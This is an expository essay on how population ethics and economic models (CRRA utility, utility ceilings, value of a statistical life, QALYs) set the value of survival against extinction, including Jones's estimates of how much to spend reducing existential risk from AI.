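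McMahan's other argument is harder to answer. Suppose we could populate a distant planet with a great many people who would have good lives and far fewer who would have bad ones. If happy lives count for nothing, doing so seems wrong because of the bad lives, a result that even Roberts finds suspect. Roberts replies that each possible person has a high chance of a good life and a small chance of a bad one, and that we would think it permissible to take such a gamble on behalf of our own child. But Roberts also accepts that the populated planet, once the bad lives have come about, is a worse outcome than the empty one. By the same reasoning, a human future with a few miserable people in it would seem to be worse than one without any further people, however happy the rest were. Roberts holds only that it is permissible to bring such a future about, which gives little reassurance to someone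 who wants to compare the value of survival with the value of extinction.

Roberts also answers Broome by arguing that adding a happy person can leave the world exactly as good as before, provided that no available alternative would have been better for that person. In the earlier table, B is exactly as good as A if they are the only options. If C is also available, B is worse than both A and C, because Beom-seok could have had 6. The argument that B and C must be equally good then fails. But we then have to accept that whether one world is better than another can depend on whether a third is available.

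McMahan's paper ends with a dilemma, which Roberts quotes. If the reason to create happy people is weak, extinction is less bad than many believe. If it is strong, people have a duty to have children far more often than most would accept. The number of future people may soften this dilemma a little. If a future life counted for only a hundredth as much as a present one, and a thousand future people were at stake for each person now alive, the loss of the future people would still weigh ten times as much as the deaths of the living. A weight that small could be too little to oblige a couple to have a child, while the loss of future people could still be the main reason to prevent extinction. Roberts objects to views of this kind on the grounds that people who hold them tend not to say what the ratio is, and that no number of new lives seems to make up for one existing person's ruin.

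Even if Roberts is right, extinction can be worse than the same number of ordinary deaths. Handfield's *A good exit* starts from the fact that humanity cannot last forever, because the stars will eventually go out, so the only question is when. Handfield argues that the main harm is to the final generations. Extinction would cut short many of the projects that give people's lives meaning, such as research, traditions and institutions, because these need later people to carry them on. This harm can be expressed as a lower value for dying in a catastrophe that leaves no successors. If an ordinary early death is equivalent to 2 on the scale of the opening gamble, and dying together with everyone else is one point worse, the tolerated risk for people now alive falls from 29% to 2 / (9 − 1), or 25%.

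## Utility functions with a ceiling and the sign given to being alive

Economic models of extinction risk usually calculate the value of a year of life from a person's consumption that year. The standard way to do this is with a family of functions called CRRA utility. Economists pay close attention to the function's curvature because it determines how people save, insure and invest. The function's level determines whether being alive counts as better or worse than being dead, but it doesn't affect those decisions, so economists have not settled on a single convention for setting it.

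### How CRRA utility works

CRRA stands for constant relative risk aversion. Someone with this kind of utility function has the same attitude to gambling a given percentage of their consumption whether they are rich or poor. With c for yearly consumption, the function is

u(c) = c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), or log c when γ = 1.

The number γ sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as a person consumes more. The benefit of one more dollar to someone who consumes c is proportional to c^(−γ), so when γ is 2, a dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone who consumes twice as much.

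When γ is 2, the formula reduces to −1/c. If we count consumption in multiples of today's level, utility is −1 now, −1/2 after consumption doubles and −1/4 after it doubles again. Each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so the gains always total less than 1 and utility stays below 0. Every γ above 1 produces a ceiling. At γ = 1, each doubling adds the same amount, about 0.69, and there is no ceiling.

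Utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Halving consumption lowers utility from −1 to −2, and halving it again lowers utility to −4. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) counts CRRA among the most commonly used utility functions in theory and practice, but applies it only to amounts that stay some distance above zero.

A utility function that rises from minus infinity towards 0 has only negative values. This is a problem if an economist gives death the value 0, because every life then counts as worse than death.

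### One gamble under four conventions

Suppose everyone consumes $40,000 a year, roughly the American average used in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), the working paper behind the 2024 article. A new technology would either raise this to $400,000 or kill everyone. Death is worth 0 and γ is 2 throughout. As before, the tolerated risk is the gain from success divided by the difference between success and death.

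| Utility | Unit of consumption | Now | After success | Tolerated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1/c | today's level | −1 | −0.1 | extinction is the best outcome |
| 1 − 1/c | today's level | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 / 0.9: any risk short of certainty |
| 7 − 1/c | today's level | 6 | 6.9 | 0.9 / 6.9 = 13% |
| 1 − 1/c | one dollar | 0.999975 | 0.9999975 | 0.0000225 / 0.9999975 = 0.002% |

The four functions lead to the same choices except where death is involved.

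In the first row, even the improved life scores below 0, so the gamble gets better as the probability of extinction rises, just as it does on theories that give every life a negative value.

The 7 in the third row is Jones's life constant, written ū, which he adds so that being alive scores above being dead. It is also the new ceiling, because 7 − 1/c gets closer to 7 as consumption grows but never reaches it. Jones picks 7 because it makes a year of average American life worth six times a year's consumption, a ratio that comes from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. Hall and Jones used the same kind of constant in 2007, and explain that many earlier papers kept γ between 0 and 1 because they left this constant out.

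The last three rows are more alike than they look. Each function equals zero at some level of consumption, the neutral consumption, where a year of life is worth no more than being dead. This level is $40,000 a year in the second row, $5,714 in the third (where 7 − 1/c is zero at c = 1/7), and one dollar in the fourth. Since 7 − 1/c is 7 times (1 − 1/(7c)), we could get the third row's 13% from the formula 1 − 1/c by measuring consumption in units of $5,714. The four conventions therefore differ in how poor they assume someone has to be before death is no loss to them, and under the first row's convention death is no loss at any level of consumption.

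### What "minus one" assumes

Textbooks often write CRRA utility as (c^(1 − γ) − 1) / (1 − γ), which at γ = 2 is 1 − 1/c. The −1 in the numerator is included for convenience, so that the formula converges to log c as γ approaches 1 instead of diverging. It also makes utility zero at c = 1 for every γ. If death is also assigned a utility of 0, a life with one unit of consumption is exactly neutral, whatever the unit is.

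Measuring consumption in thousands of dollars instead of dollars raises the tolerated risk in the example from 0.002% to 2.3%, because today's consumption is now 40 units and the calculation becomes (1/40 − 1/400) / (1 − 1/400). Measuring it in dollars per day gives about 0.8%. The choice of unit should not affect the answer, but here it is a moral assumption that a reader could easily mistake for a bookkeeping detail.

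*The Economics of p(doom)* uses the "minus one" form and measures consumption in units of the minimum a person needs to survive, so the results do not depend on the currency. Life at the edge of subsistence then has zero utility, the same as being dead. This is a substantive assumption, and people could reasonably disagree with it.

The paper's numbers are harder to reconcile with this definition. Its planner tolerates a 0.00115% risk of immediate extinction when γ is 2, the discount rate is 3% and growth rises from 1.75% to 30% a year. We can work backwards from this risk to the level of consumption it implies. If people now consume C units, discounted future welfare is 1/0.03 − 1/(0.0475 × C) without the technology and 1/0.03 − 1/(0.33 × C) with it. The difference divided by welfare with the technology is very nearly 0.54/C. Setting this equal to 0.0000115 gives a C of about 47,000.

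People today would therefore be consuming 47,000 times the subsistence minimum. The 47,000 looks like a yearly income in dollars, which would put subsistence at one dollar a year. Jones puts American living standards at about 50 times those of the least developed countries. If C were 50, the tolerated risk would be about 0.54/50, or 1.1%, more than 900 times the published figure. A planner who tolerates a 1.1% risk is still cautious, but the extreme caution implied by the published figure seems to come mostly from the choice of unit.

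### When a higher death rate counts as a gain

Models of extinction risk multiply welfare by the probability of survival. If yearly welfare is −1, a 99% chance of survival is worth −0.99 and a 98% chance is worth −0.98, so the more dangerous option scores higher. Similarly, in Hall and Jones's basic model, 80 years at −1 would be worth −80 and 40 years would be worth −40, so the shorter life would score higher. They note that negative utility also breaks the usual method of finding the best policy, because the equations it relies on no longer identify a maximum.

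Adding a life constant makes utility positive for the average American but not for everybody. Someone living on a fiftieth of average American consumption, $800 a year, has a yearly utility of 7 − 50 = −43 under the third row's function. A model that applied this function to the whole world would count that person's death as a gain large enough to cancel the deaths of seven average Americans at 6 each. This is a good reason not to apply the function so far from the incomes used to set its constant. With γ at 1 and the same value for an average American life, the person on $800 would score 6 + log(1/50), or about 2.1. Whether a very poor person's life has positive or negative value can therefore depend on γ, which economists usually choose for other reasons.

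Hall and Jones also describe a subtler problem, which Rosen noticed: a higher death rate can look attractive even when every year of life has positive utility. Suppose someone has $400,000 to spend over a lifetime, and yearly utility is again 7 − 1/c. Over 40 years this provides $10,000 a year, so c is 1/4, yearly utility is 3 and the total is 120. Over 35 years it provides $11,429 a year, so c is 2/7, yearly utility is 3.5 and the total is 122.5. The shorter life has the higher total because the same money is spread over fewer years. This happens whenever a year of life is worth less than a year's consumption, which for this function is true at any yearly income below $11,429.

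### Room above and room below

A ceiling limits how much risk any amount of wealth can justify. Write A for the distance from people's present utility up to the ceiling, and B for the distance from their present utility down to death. Unlimited consumption would gain them A, and the difference between that outcome and death is A + B, so the highest risk they would tolerate for it is

A / (A + B).

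With the utility function 7 − 1/c, present utility is 6, so A is 1, B is 6 and the limit is 1/7, or 14.3%. A tenfold rise in consumption already justified a 13% risk. Infinite wealth adds so little because the tenfold rise covers nine tenths of the distance to the ceiling.

In Jones's general formula, the limit is 1 / (1 + (γ − 1) × v), where v is the value of a year of life in years of consumption. In the table, v stays at 6 and γ varies. With consumption measured in multiples of today's level, present utility is 6 in every row, and for γ above 1 the constant is 6 + 1/(γ − 1). At γ = 3, the constant is 6.5, success is worth 6.5 − 1/200 = 6.495, and the tolerated risk is 0.495 / 6.495, or 7.6%. Neutral consumption is 0.277 times today's level, the point where 1/(2c²) equals 6.5.

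| γ | Life constant (ū) | Neutral consumption | Tolerated risk, tenfold rise | Tolerated risk, unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | $99 | 27.7% | any risk short of certainty |
| 1.5 | 8 | $2,500 | 18.6% | 25% |
| 2 | 7 | $5,714 | 13.0% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 6.5 | $11,094 | 7.6% | 7.7% |

Log utility has no ceiling, so a large enough prize justifies any risk short of certain annihilation. Jones finds this unappealing and prefers values of γ above 1. But higher values have a drawback, shown in the third column. A modeller who chooses a γ of 3 because it gives cautious answers about extinction must also accept that anyone living on less than $11,000 a year would be no worse off dead.

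The acceptable risk depends on how close people already are to the ceiling as well as on the shape of the curve. Jones observes that poor people should be more willing to gamble than rich ones. If utility is 7 − 1/c, a tenfold rise in consumption justifies a 55% risk for someone on $10,000 a year, whose utility would go from 3 to 6.6, but only a 5% risk for someone on $100,000, whose utility would go from 6.6 to 6.96. Ordinary growth also lowers the acceptable risk. Jones's figure for unlimited consumption at γ = 2 is 7.1%, half the figure in the table, because people in that version of the model would get 2% richer every year without taking the gamble.

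### Adding a floor

Since CRRA utility has no floor when γ is 1 or more, extreme poverty can score far below death. Suppose the technology in the example could not kill anyone but might leave everyone with $400 a year, a hundredth of what they have now. With 7 − 1/c, this outcome is worth 7 − 100 = −93, so the highest risk people would accept is (6.9 − 6) / (6.9 + 93), or 0.9%, compared with 13% for extinction. Some may agree that universal destitution is that much worse than extinction, but here the conclusion follows from the formula, without anyone having considered destitution.

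When γ is below 1, utility has a floor at 0 and no ceiling. At γ = 0.5, utility is 2√c, no constant is needed, and the tenfold rise justifies a risk of 1 − 1/√10, or 68%. The drawback is that a year of life is always worth exactly two years of consumption, however rich people become and whatever they actually pay for safety.

Another common function, constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), has both a floor and a ceiling. *Risk Aversion Reversals* writes it as (1 − e^(−ac)) / a, which is 0 when someone consumes nothing and never exceeds 1/a. To make a year of life worth six years of consumption at today's level, as in Jones's calibration, a has to be about 2.92. Utility today is then already 94.6% of the way from the floor to the ceiling, and the tenfold rise in consumption takes it almost to 100%, so people tolerate a risk of about 5.4%. This is less than half of the 13% from 7 − 1/c, even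 though both functions put the same value on a year of life today, because the CARA function leaves less to gain from higher consumption. It is also never negative, so it can't represent lives worse than death and is unsuitable for anyone who thinks poverty can make a life that bad.

### A ceiling on the value of the whole world

The ceilings discussed so far limit how good one year of one person's life can be. Longer lives and larger populations can still add value without limit, which is why the acceptable risk in Jones's models is much higher when the technology also reduces ordinary mortality. Some decision theorists want to cap total value as well.

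*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) motivates the idea with a story. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks worth taking, because it multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only a tenth of a percent. You die that night, after 50,000 trades have left you with less than one chance in 10^21 of an unimaginably long life.

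There are three ways out, all uncomfortable. The first is to be reckless and approve every trade. The second is to be timid and hold that some trade is bad however much it increases the prize. The third is to deny that the last ticket is better than the first if each ticket is better than the one before. For anyone who ranks gambles by expected value, being timid is equivalent to putting a ceiling on value. Recklessness is close to what other writers call fanaticism. In extinction gambles, it means that the tolerated risk approaches 100% as the prize grows, just as it did under log utility.

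Let V be the total value of the world, with 0 for extinction, and suppose that what matters for decisions is V / (V + 10), which has a ceiling of 1. A world with V at 1 scores 0.09, so its inhabitants should accept up to a 91% risk of extinction for a sufficiently good future. The limit falls to 50% when V is 10 and to 10% when V is 90. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of essays on what makes the long-term future valuable, uses gambles like these to define its scale. Extinction is 0, the best future humanity could feasibly achieve is 1, and a future scores 0.7 if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of the best future and a 30% chance of extinction. The highest acceptable risk of extinction for a chance at the best future is therefore 1 minus the score of the status quo.

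The main reasons for accepting a ceiling are the problems that arise without one. In the St Petersburg gamble there is a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. By expected value, the gamble is better than every prize it can give, even though it always gives one of them. Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless theory, whether or not it uses expected values, has a version of this problem or violates an even more compelling principle. They also show that, on weak assumptions, someone who is reckless about finite prizes must prefer any chance of an infinite prize, however small, to any certain finite prize.

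*A Resolution of St. Petersburg Paradox* (2021) reports that Karl Menger thought an upper limit on utility was the only solution to the paradox. It also mentions an argument from neuroscience that a person's sense of value cannot keep rising beyond some point because neurons can fire only so fast. This may support a ceiling on how good a moment can feel, but it is irrelevant to whether a second happy planet is worth as much as the first. The paper credits Martin (2008) with the objection that any particular limit is subjective and would differ between people.

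Instead of imposing a ceiling, some theorists keep utilities unbounded and rank these gambles without giving them numerical expected values, according to *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025). Kosonen, in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, lists discounting small probabilities among the other alternatives. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, argues for rejecting fanaticism, while Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that the drawbacks of doing so outweigh the benefits.

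One of Wilkinson's complaints is that our rankings would depend on remote events nobody can affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. The function V / (V + 10) shows how large this effect can be. Suppose humanity's future is worth 10 as things stand, 100 if the technology works and 0 if we go extinct. If nothing else in the universe has value, the three scores are 0.5, 0.909 and 0, and the tolerated risk is 0.409 / 0.909, or 45%. Now suppose that past people and distant civilisations contribute 1,000 units whatever we do. The totals are 1,010, 1,100 and 1,000, the scores are 0.990196, 0.990991 and 0.990099, and the tolerated risk is 0.000795 / 0.000892, or 89%. Without a ceiling it would be 90 / 100, or 90%.

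Forethought concludes that if the universe is as big as leading theories suggest, a ceiling on its total value makes little practical difference to human choices. Those choices would affect only a small part of the total, and a small enough piece of a curve is almost straight. One could instead cap the difference that humanity makes and ignore everything else, but then one option can rank below another even though it gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value.

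A large background population, meaning people our choices don't affect, can also move the zero point. Some theories of population value multiply a function of average welfare by a function of population size. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) proves that with a large enough background population, these theories rank options as critical-level utilitarianism does, with the critical level equal to the background's average welfare. If that average is 8 on the 0 to 10 scale, these theories imply that adding a human future at 7 makes the world worse.

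Worlds near the ceiling raise another difficulty. Beckstead and Thomas compare two gambles on a coin toss. The first gives 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10^10 years is already close enough to the ceiling, the extra second of misery outweighs the extra 70 orders of magnitude of happiness. A ceiling can also still favor long shots. In a utopia with a long and happy history, helping everyone alive would add almost no utility, since the world is already near the ceiling. On this view, the inhabitants might do better to help a few people in a way that works only if a far-fetched conspiracy theory about their past is true, because only then would the world have room to improve.

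Most futures contain both happiness and suffering, and Forethought points out that a ceiling can apply to the two jointly or separately. Suppose a future has 100 units of good and 50 of bad, and we use the same function, mirrored for negative amounts. If we subtract the bad from the good first, the remaining 50 units score 50/60, or 0.83. If we score them separately, the result is 100/110 − 50/60, or 0.08. The first method puts this future most of the way to the ceiling, so the highest tolerable risk of extinction for a chance at a perfect future is 17%. The second makes it barely better than extinction, so the tolerable risk is 92%.

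The mirrored function also has a floor, at −1, which Forethought, like Beckstead and Thomas, finds harder to accept than a ceiling. A world whose total is −90 scores −0.9. Adding any amount of suffering can lower its score by at most 0.1, while returning to 0 would raise it by 0.9. Under this function, its inhabitants should therefore accept almost a 90% chance of unlimited further suffering in exchange for a little over a 10% chance of relief. It seems wrong for additional suffering to matter less because there is already so much of it.

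Removing the floor and keeping the ceiling avoids this result but makes the utility function more likely to favour extinction. If the best possible future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, a 99% chance of the best future with a 1% chance of one worth −100 has an expected value of 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is worse than extinction. Forethought warns that views which subtract bads from goods before applying the ceiling may favour extinction for this reason.

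## Choices about risk: the value of a statistical life

Decisions about saving and investing reveal nothing about the life constant, but choices that involve death do, and people make them whenever they take a dangerous job for higher pay or spend more on a safer car. Economists summarise such choices in the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is what people pay to remove a small risk of death, divided by the size of that risk. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so their VSL is $10 million. US agencies routinely use figures of about that size or more in safety policy, according to Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*

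### From a wage premium to the value of a year

Rosen (1988), in *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy*, starts from wages in risky American occupations in 1968. Workers earned about $4 more a week for each extra 1 in 1,000 risk of death. Over 50 working weeks that comes to $200 a year, and dividing by 0.001 gives a VSL of $200,000, or $630,000 in 1986 prices. The average worker was about 42, and his remaining life expectancy, discounted at 8% a year, is equivalent to 10.8 years. Dividing the VSL by 10.8 values each year at about $58,000, which is 2.8 times the $20,800 a year that these men earned and, Rosen assumes, spent.

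The same ratio can be written in terms of a utility function. If death is worth 0, one more year of life adds u(c). One more dollar adds u′(c), the slope of the utility function, so the year is worth u(c)/u′(c) dollars. Dividing by c turns this into years of consumption:

v = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

For the United States, Jones divides $10 million by the 40 years that a 40-year-old might still live, which gives $250,000 a year. Dividing that by consumption of about $40,000 gives a v of about 6. With consumption measured in multiples of today's level, c and u′(c) are both 1 today, so utility today has to be 6 and, when γ is 2, the life constant has to be 7.

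Hall and Jones use this approach to explain why rich countries spend so much on health. When γ is above 1, the value of a year of life grows faster than consumption, so a society that gets richer should spend a growing share of its income on extending life. In most of their projections, the optimal share for the United States to spend on health passes 30% by the middle of the century.

The figure of 6 is less certain than its frequent use suggests. Jones doesn't discount the 40 years. Discounting at 4% reduces them to 16.9 years, by Rosen's figure, so the same $10 million makes a year worth $592,000, or nearly 15 years of consumption. When γ is 2, the tolerated risk for a tenfold rise in consumption then falls from 13% to 0.9 / 15.7, or about 6%. In the 2025 paper, Jones puts consumption at $56,000. Without discounting, that would lower v to about 4.5 and raise the tolerated risk to 0.9 /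 5.4, or 17%. The VSL is also uncertain. Rosen mentions that estimates based on the risks of whole industries, instead of occupations, are up to five times higher.

### Small risks and large ones

A VSL already includes the zero point, because it is the gap in utility between living and being dead, converted into money. Multiplying a 1 in 10,000 risk of death by the VSL gives what people would pay to avoid it, without any other information about their utility. The lecture *How to value a person's life* states the underlying principle that the badness of a risk to life is proportional to the probability of dying. If we accept expected utility, this holds for large risks too, but what people would pay is no longer proportional to the risk, because each further dollar is harder to give up than the last.

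Suppose someone whose v is 6 can escape an immediate risk p by giving up a share f of consumption in every remaining year. The largest share they would give up is the f that solves u(1 − f) = (1 − p) × 6. When γ is 2, this becomes 7 − 1/(1 − f) = 6 − 6p, so f = 6p / (1 + 6p). The same steps give f = 1 − e^(−6p) when γ is 1 and f = 1 − 1/√(1 + 12p) when γ is 3.

| Risk avoided (p) | Multiplying by the VSL (6p) | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
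|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 6% | 5.8% | 5.7% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 60% | 45% | 38% | 33% |
| 50% | 300% | 95% | 75% | 62% |
| 100% | 600% | 99.8% | 86% | 72% |

For risks like those in the wage data, the columns match. At a 10% risk they differ, so multiplying by the VSL is no longer a fair approximation. In the last row, a person facing certain death pays until only neutral consumption is left. *Life and time*, a teaching note, considers the same problem and concludes that the person would give up everything, which is right only if a life with no consumption is no worse than death.

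The shape of the curve also matters when gains are large. A technology that raised consumption by 1% would justify a risk of between 0.16% and 0.17% whether γ is 1, 2 or 3. For the tenfold rise, the justified risk is 28%, 13% or 8%, respectively. We can't infer from wages which of these is right, because no employer offers ten times the pay for a job with a one in eight chance of death.

### The income at which life is worth nothing

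The value of a year also determines neutral consumption. For γ above 1, utility is zero when c^(1 − γ) / (γ − 1) equals the life constant, v + 1/(γ − 1). Multiplying both sides by γ − 1 and solving for c gives

neutral consumption = today's consumption × [1 + (γ − 1) × v]^(−1/(γ − 1)),

or today's consumption × e^(−v) when γ is 1. With a v of 6 and consumption of $40,000, this produces the earlier figures of $99 for log utility (40,000 × e^(−6)), about $5,700 for a γ of 2 (40,000 / 7) and about $11,100 for a γ of 3 (40,000 / √13). The three curves agree exactly about the average American, the one person the data describe, and disagree by a factor of more than 100 about where life stops being worth living.

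Rosen's theory also has a level of consumption below which a person would prefer death, though Rosen doesn't put a dollar figure on it. Applying the formula to Rosen's ratio of 2.8, with γ at 2, gives 20,800 / 3.8, or about $5,500 in 1986 prices.

In 2005, Gary Becker, Tomas Philipson and Rodrigo Soares applied the method to poorer countries to estimate how much gains in life expectancy had added to welfare between 1960 and 2000. For each country they imagined a person who receives its average income every year and faces its death rates, then asked how much extra income would make up for going back to the death rates of 1960. Elías reproduces their results in *La Salud como Capital Humano Parte 2*. In South Asia, 19 more years of life expectancy were worth $635 a year, while in Europe and Central Asia 8 more years were worth $1,809. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 5 more years were worth $72 a year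 on an average income of $1,573. Because that value is positive, the typical income there must have been above neutral consumption in their calibration. If they had set neutral consumption above that income, the extra years would have counted as a loss.

Jones's calibration can be checked against the same incomes. The table expresses each region's income in 2000 as a share of North America's, to avoid mixing prices from different years, and sets North Americans' yearly utility at 6.

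| Region | Income relative to North America | Utility, γ = 1 | Utility, γ = 2 | Utility, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and Central Asia | 56% | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| World average | 22% | 4.5 | 2.5 | −3.8 |
| East Asia and Pacific | 18% | 4.3 | 1.4 | −9.2 |
| South Asia | 7% | 3.4 | −7.0 | −92 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 5% | 3.0 | −14 | −212 |

With γ at 3, a person on the world's average income in 2000 would have been better off dead. With γ at 2, so would someone on the average income of South Asia or Sub-Saharan Africa. But people this poor go to great lengths to stay alive, so we can't use a life constant fitted to Americans to judge which lives are worth living elsewhere. This holds even though many Asian incomes have risen a great deal since 2000 and income is only a rough guide to consumption.

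### What poor people pay for safety

Direct evidence would settle some of this, but little exists. Viscusi and Aldy, in *The Value of a Statistical Life*, reviewed more than 60 studies of pay for deadly risks, but the studies covered only ten countries. A later search by Robinson and colleagues found VSL studies for 15 countries, none of them poor. Viscusi and Masterman, in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, conclude that most countries should borrow the American figure and adjust it for income.

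The adjustment uses an income elasticity, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. A borrowed VSL adjusted this way shrinks as income falls but never reaches zero. The method therefore assumes that life has positive value at every income, so it can't be used to find neutral consumption.

The elasticity does provide some evidence about γ. Under CRRA utility, the value of a year in dollars, u(c)/u′(c), has an elasticity of γ + 1/v. At a v of 6, the elasticity should be about 1.2 for a γ of 1 (log utility), 2.2 for a γ of 2 and 3.2 for a γ of 3. Viscusi and Aldy estimate 0.5 to 0.6, and Robinson and colleagues recommend 1.0 to 1.4 for countries without studies of their own. Both ranges fit a γ of about 1 or less much better than a γ of 2 or 3.

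This is a problem for anyone who uses a high γ to justify caution about extinction. The curve that fits these elasticities best and gives poor people's lives positive welfare also implies that a tenfold rise in consumption justifies a 28% risk of killing everyone. CRRA utility uses a single number to describe both how bad poverty is and how little the rich gain from more consumption, so one possible solution is to drop it. The CARA function is the cautious alternative that never goes below zero, but its elasticity is about 3.1 at today's American income when v is 6, so it fits the evidence on income no better than a γ of 3 does.

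A low VSL in a poor country is also easy to misread, because VSL can differ between countries much more than utility does. Under log utility, someone living on a twentieth of American consumption has a yearly utility of 3, half the American figure. Their VSL is only 3 × 0.05 / 6, or 2.5%, of the American one, about $250,000, mostly because each dollar matters more to someone with so little money. A government that compared deaths by VSL would treat one American death as equal to 40 deaths among people this poor, although the ratio is only two under the same utility function.

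### Spending to reduce the risk from AI

The VSL is most reliable for deciding how much to pay to reduce small risks. Jones applies it to AI in this way, assuming that someone will develop the technology. A VSL of $10 million implies that an American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

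How much to spend also depends on how far spending reduces the risk. In Jones's model, a one-time extinction risk arrives after ten years. The risk is 1% with no spending. Spending a full year's GDP would lower it to 0.75%, and unlimited spending could lower it to 0.5%. At the best level of spending, the expected years of life gained from the last dollar are worth as much as the consumption given up.

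With these baseline numbers, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best level of spending falls to 8.3% if either the initial risk is 0.5% or the value of a life is $5 million, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, including initial risks from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In about a third of the simulations, the best policy was to spend nothing, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

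Very little of this depends on the curvature of utility. The baseline solution is the share s at which

e^(6.93 × s) = 4.23 × (1 − s)^γ.

The 6.93 is ten years times 0.693, the rate at which spending removes the removable risk. The 4.23 is 6.93 × 0.005 × 122, where 0.005 is the removable risk and 122 is the value of a remaining life in years of consumption. Jones gets 122 by starting from 180, taking three quarters of it because people will be ten years older, and discounting the result by 1% a year. Setting γ to 2 reproduces Jones's 15.8%. Raising γ from 1 to 3 lowers that figure only from 18% to 14%, but it cuts the tolerated risk for a tenfold rise in consumption by nearly three quarters. So someone who has no idea where neutral consumption lies can still use Jones's estimate of what safety is worth if they accept the VSL and the guesses about what spending can do, though there is much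 less evidence for those guesses than for the VSL.

In *Existential AI risk*, a discussion of the paper, Chevalier (2025) accepts that society should invest significantly but questions the benchmark. Adding up VSLs assumes that losing everyone is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths, and the public may not agree. To test this, Chevalier looks at US spending on deflecting asteroids. The programme cost $3 billion on a generous estimate, and a rough guess is that it lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. With 340 million people, that is about 4,080 expected deaths avoided at around $0.75 million each, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's approach would suggest.

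It is hard to infer from this low spending how much people value survival. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority and only 9% thought NASA shouldn't do it, so Americans don't seem indifferent to the risk. Chevalier suggests that people may struggle to judge tiny probabilities, and that countries may wait for others to pay, since whoever deflects an asteroid protects everyone. Both problems could be worse for AI, because nobody can calculate the odds of catastrophe from orbits, and a country that holds back may lose income to one that doesn't. The low spending is a good reason to doubt that governments will follow Jones's advice, but a weaker reason to think the advice is wrong.

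Wages for dangerous work could instead understate how bad extinction would be. Jones acknowledges that many people find a 10% chance of extinction worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although each person's risk is the same. A worker who takes a dangerous job expects family and friends to outlive them. If that is some comfort, the wage they accept doesn't reflect how much worse it would be to die along with everyone else.

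### Whether fear of death measures the worth of living

Workers may demand extra pay for danger because their lives are good and they want to go on living, but also because they are afraid of dying or worried about the people who depend on them. Rosen leaves heirs out of the theory, and warns that a sudden death at work may differ from a slow one after a long illness. People who take risky jobs are probably less bothered by risk than others, which is one reason Rosen treats the estimates as lower bounds.

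Suppose that $4 million of the $10 million reflects dread of dying and only $6 million reflects the value of the years ahead. A year of life is then worth 3.6 years of consumption instead of 6, and with γ at 2, neutral consumption rises from $5,700 to 40,000 / 4.6, or about $8,700. If the dread is an error that we should ignore, the tolerated risk for a tenfold rise in consumption goes up from 13% to 0.9 / 4.5, or 20%. If dying really is that bad, apart from the years it takes away, a catastrophe would inflict this harm on everyone. Death then has a value of −2.4 instead of 0, and the tolerated risk is 0.9 / (4.5 + 2.4), which is 13% again. The VSL can therefore lead to the right tolerated risk for a gamble with the lives of existing people even when it overstates how good those lives are.

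The VSL can't do the same for people who don't yet exist, because they have no life to lose or death to dread. If part of the VSL reflects dread, a new life is worth less than the VSL. Even without dread, the VSL would measure only the value of continuing a life, not the value of adding one. Jones separates the two by putting future people in their own term, which is zero in the baseline. In one variation, Jones counts as many future people as there are people now and values each newborn life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. The best level of spending then rises from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%.

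That variation assumes every unit of welfare above the neutral level counts in favour of adding a person. Wage premiums can't help us decide whether to set the critical level higher. If it lies halfway between the neutral level and an average American life today, each future life counts for half as much. The 122 in the calculation becomes (135 + 180) × 0.904, or 285, and the best level of spending is about 25%. If the critical level is as high as an average American life, the future term disappears and the best level of spending returns to 15.8%.

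## Health valuations: QALYs and states worse than dead

Economists can use pay for dangerous work to estimate how much people value lives like their own, but not how bad a life has to become before death is no loss. Health economists study bad lives directly by describing a state of illness and asking people what risk of death they would accept, or how many years of life they would give up, to avoid it. They use the answers to place each state on a scale where full health is 1 and dead is 0.

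### Why dead is 0

Health economists use this scale to calculate quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as one QALY, a year at 0.5 counts as half, and the years after death add nothing. NICE, which issues guidance on treatments to England's National Health Service, divides a treatment's extra cost by the extra QALYs it provides, as described in its *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026).

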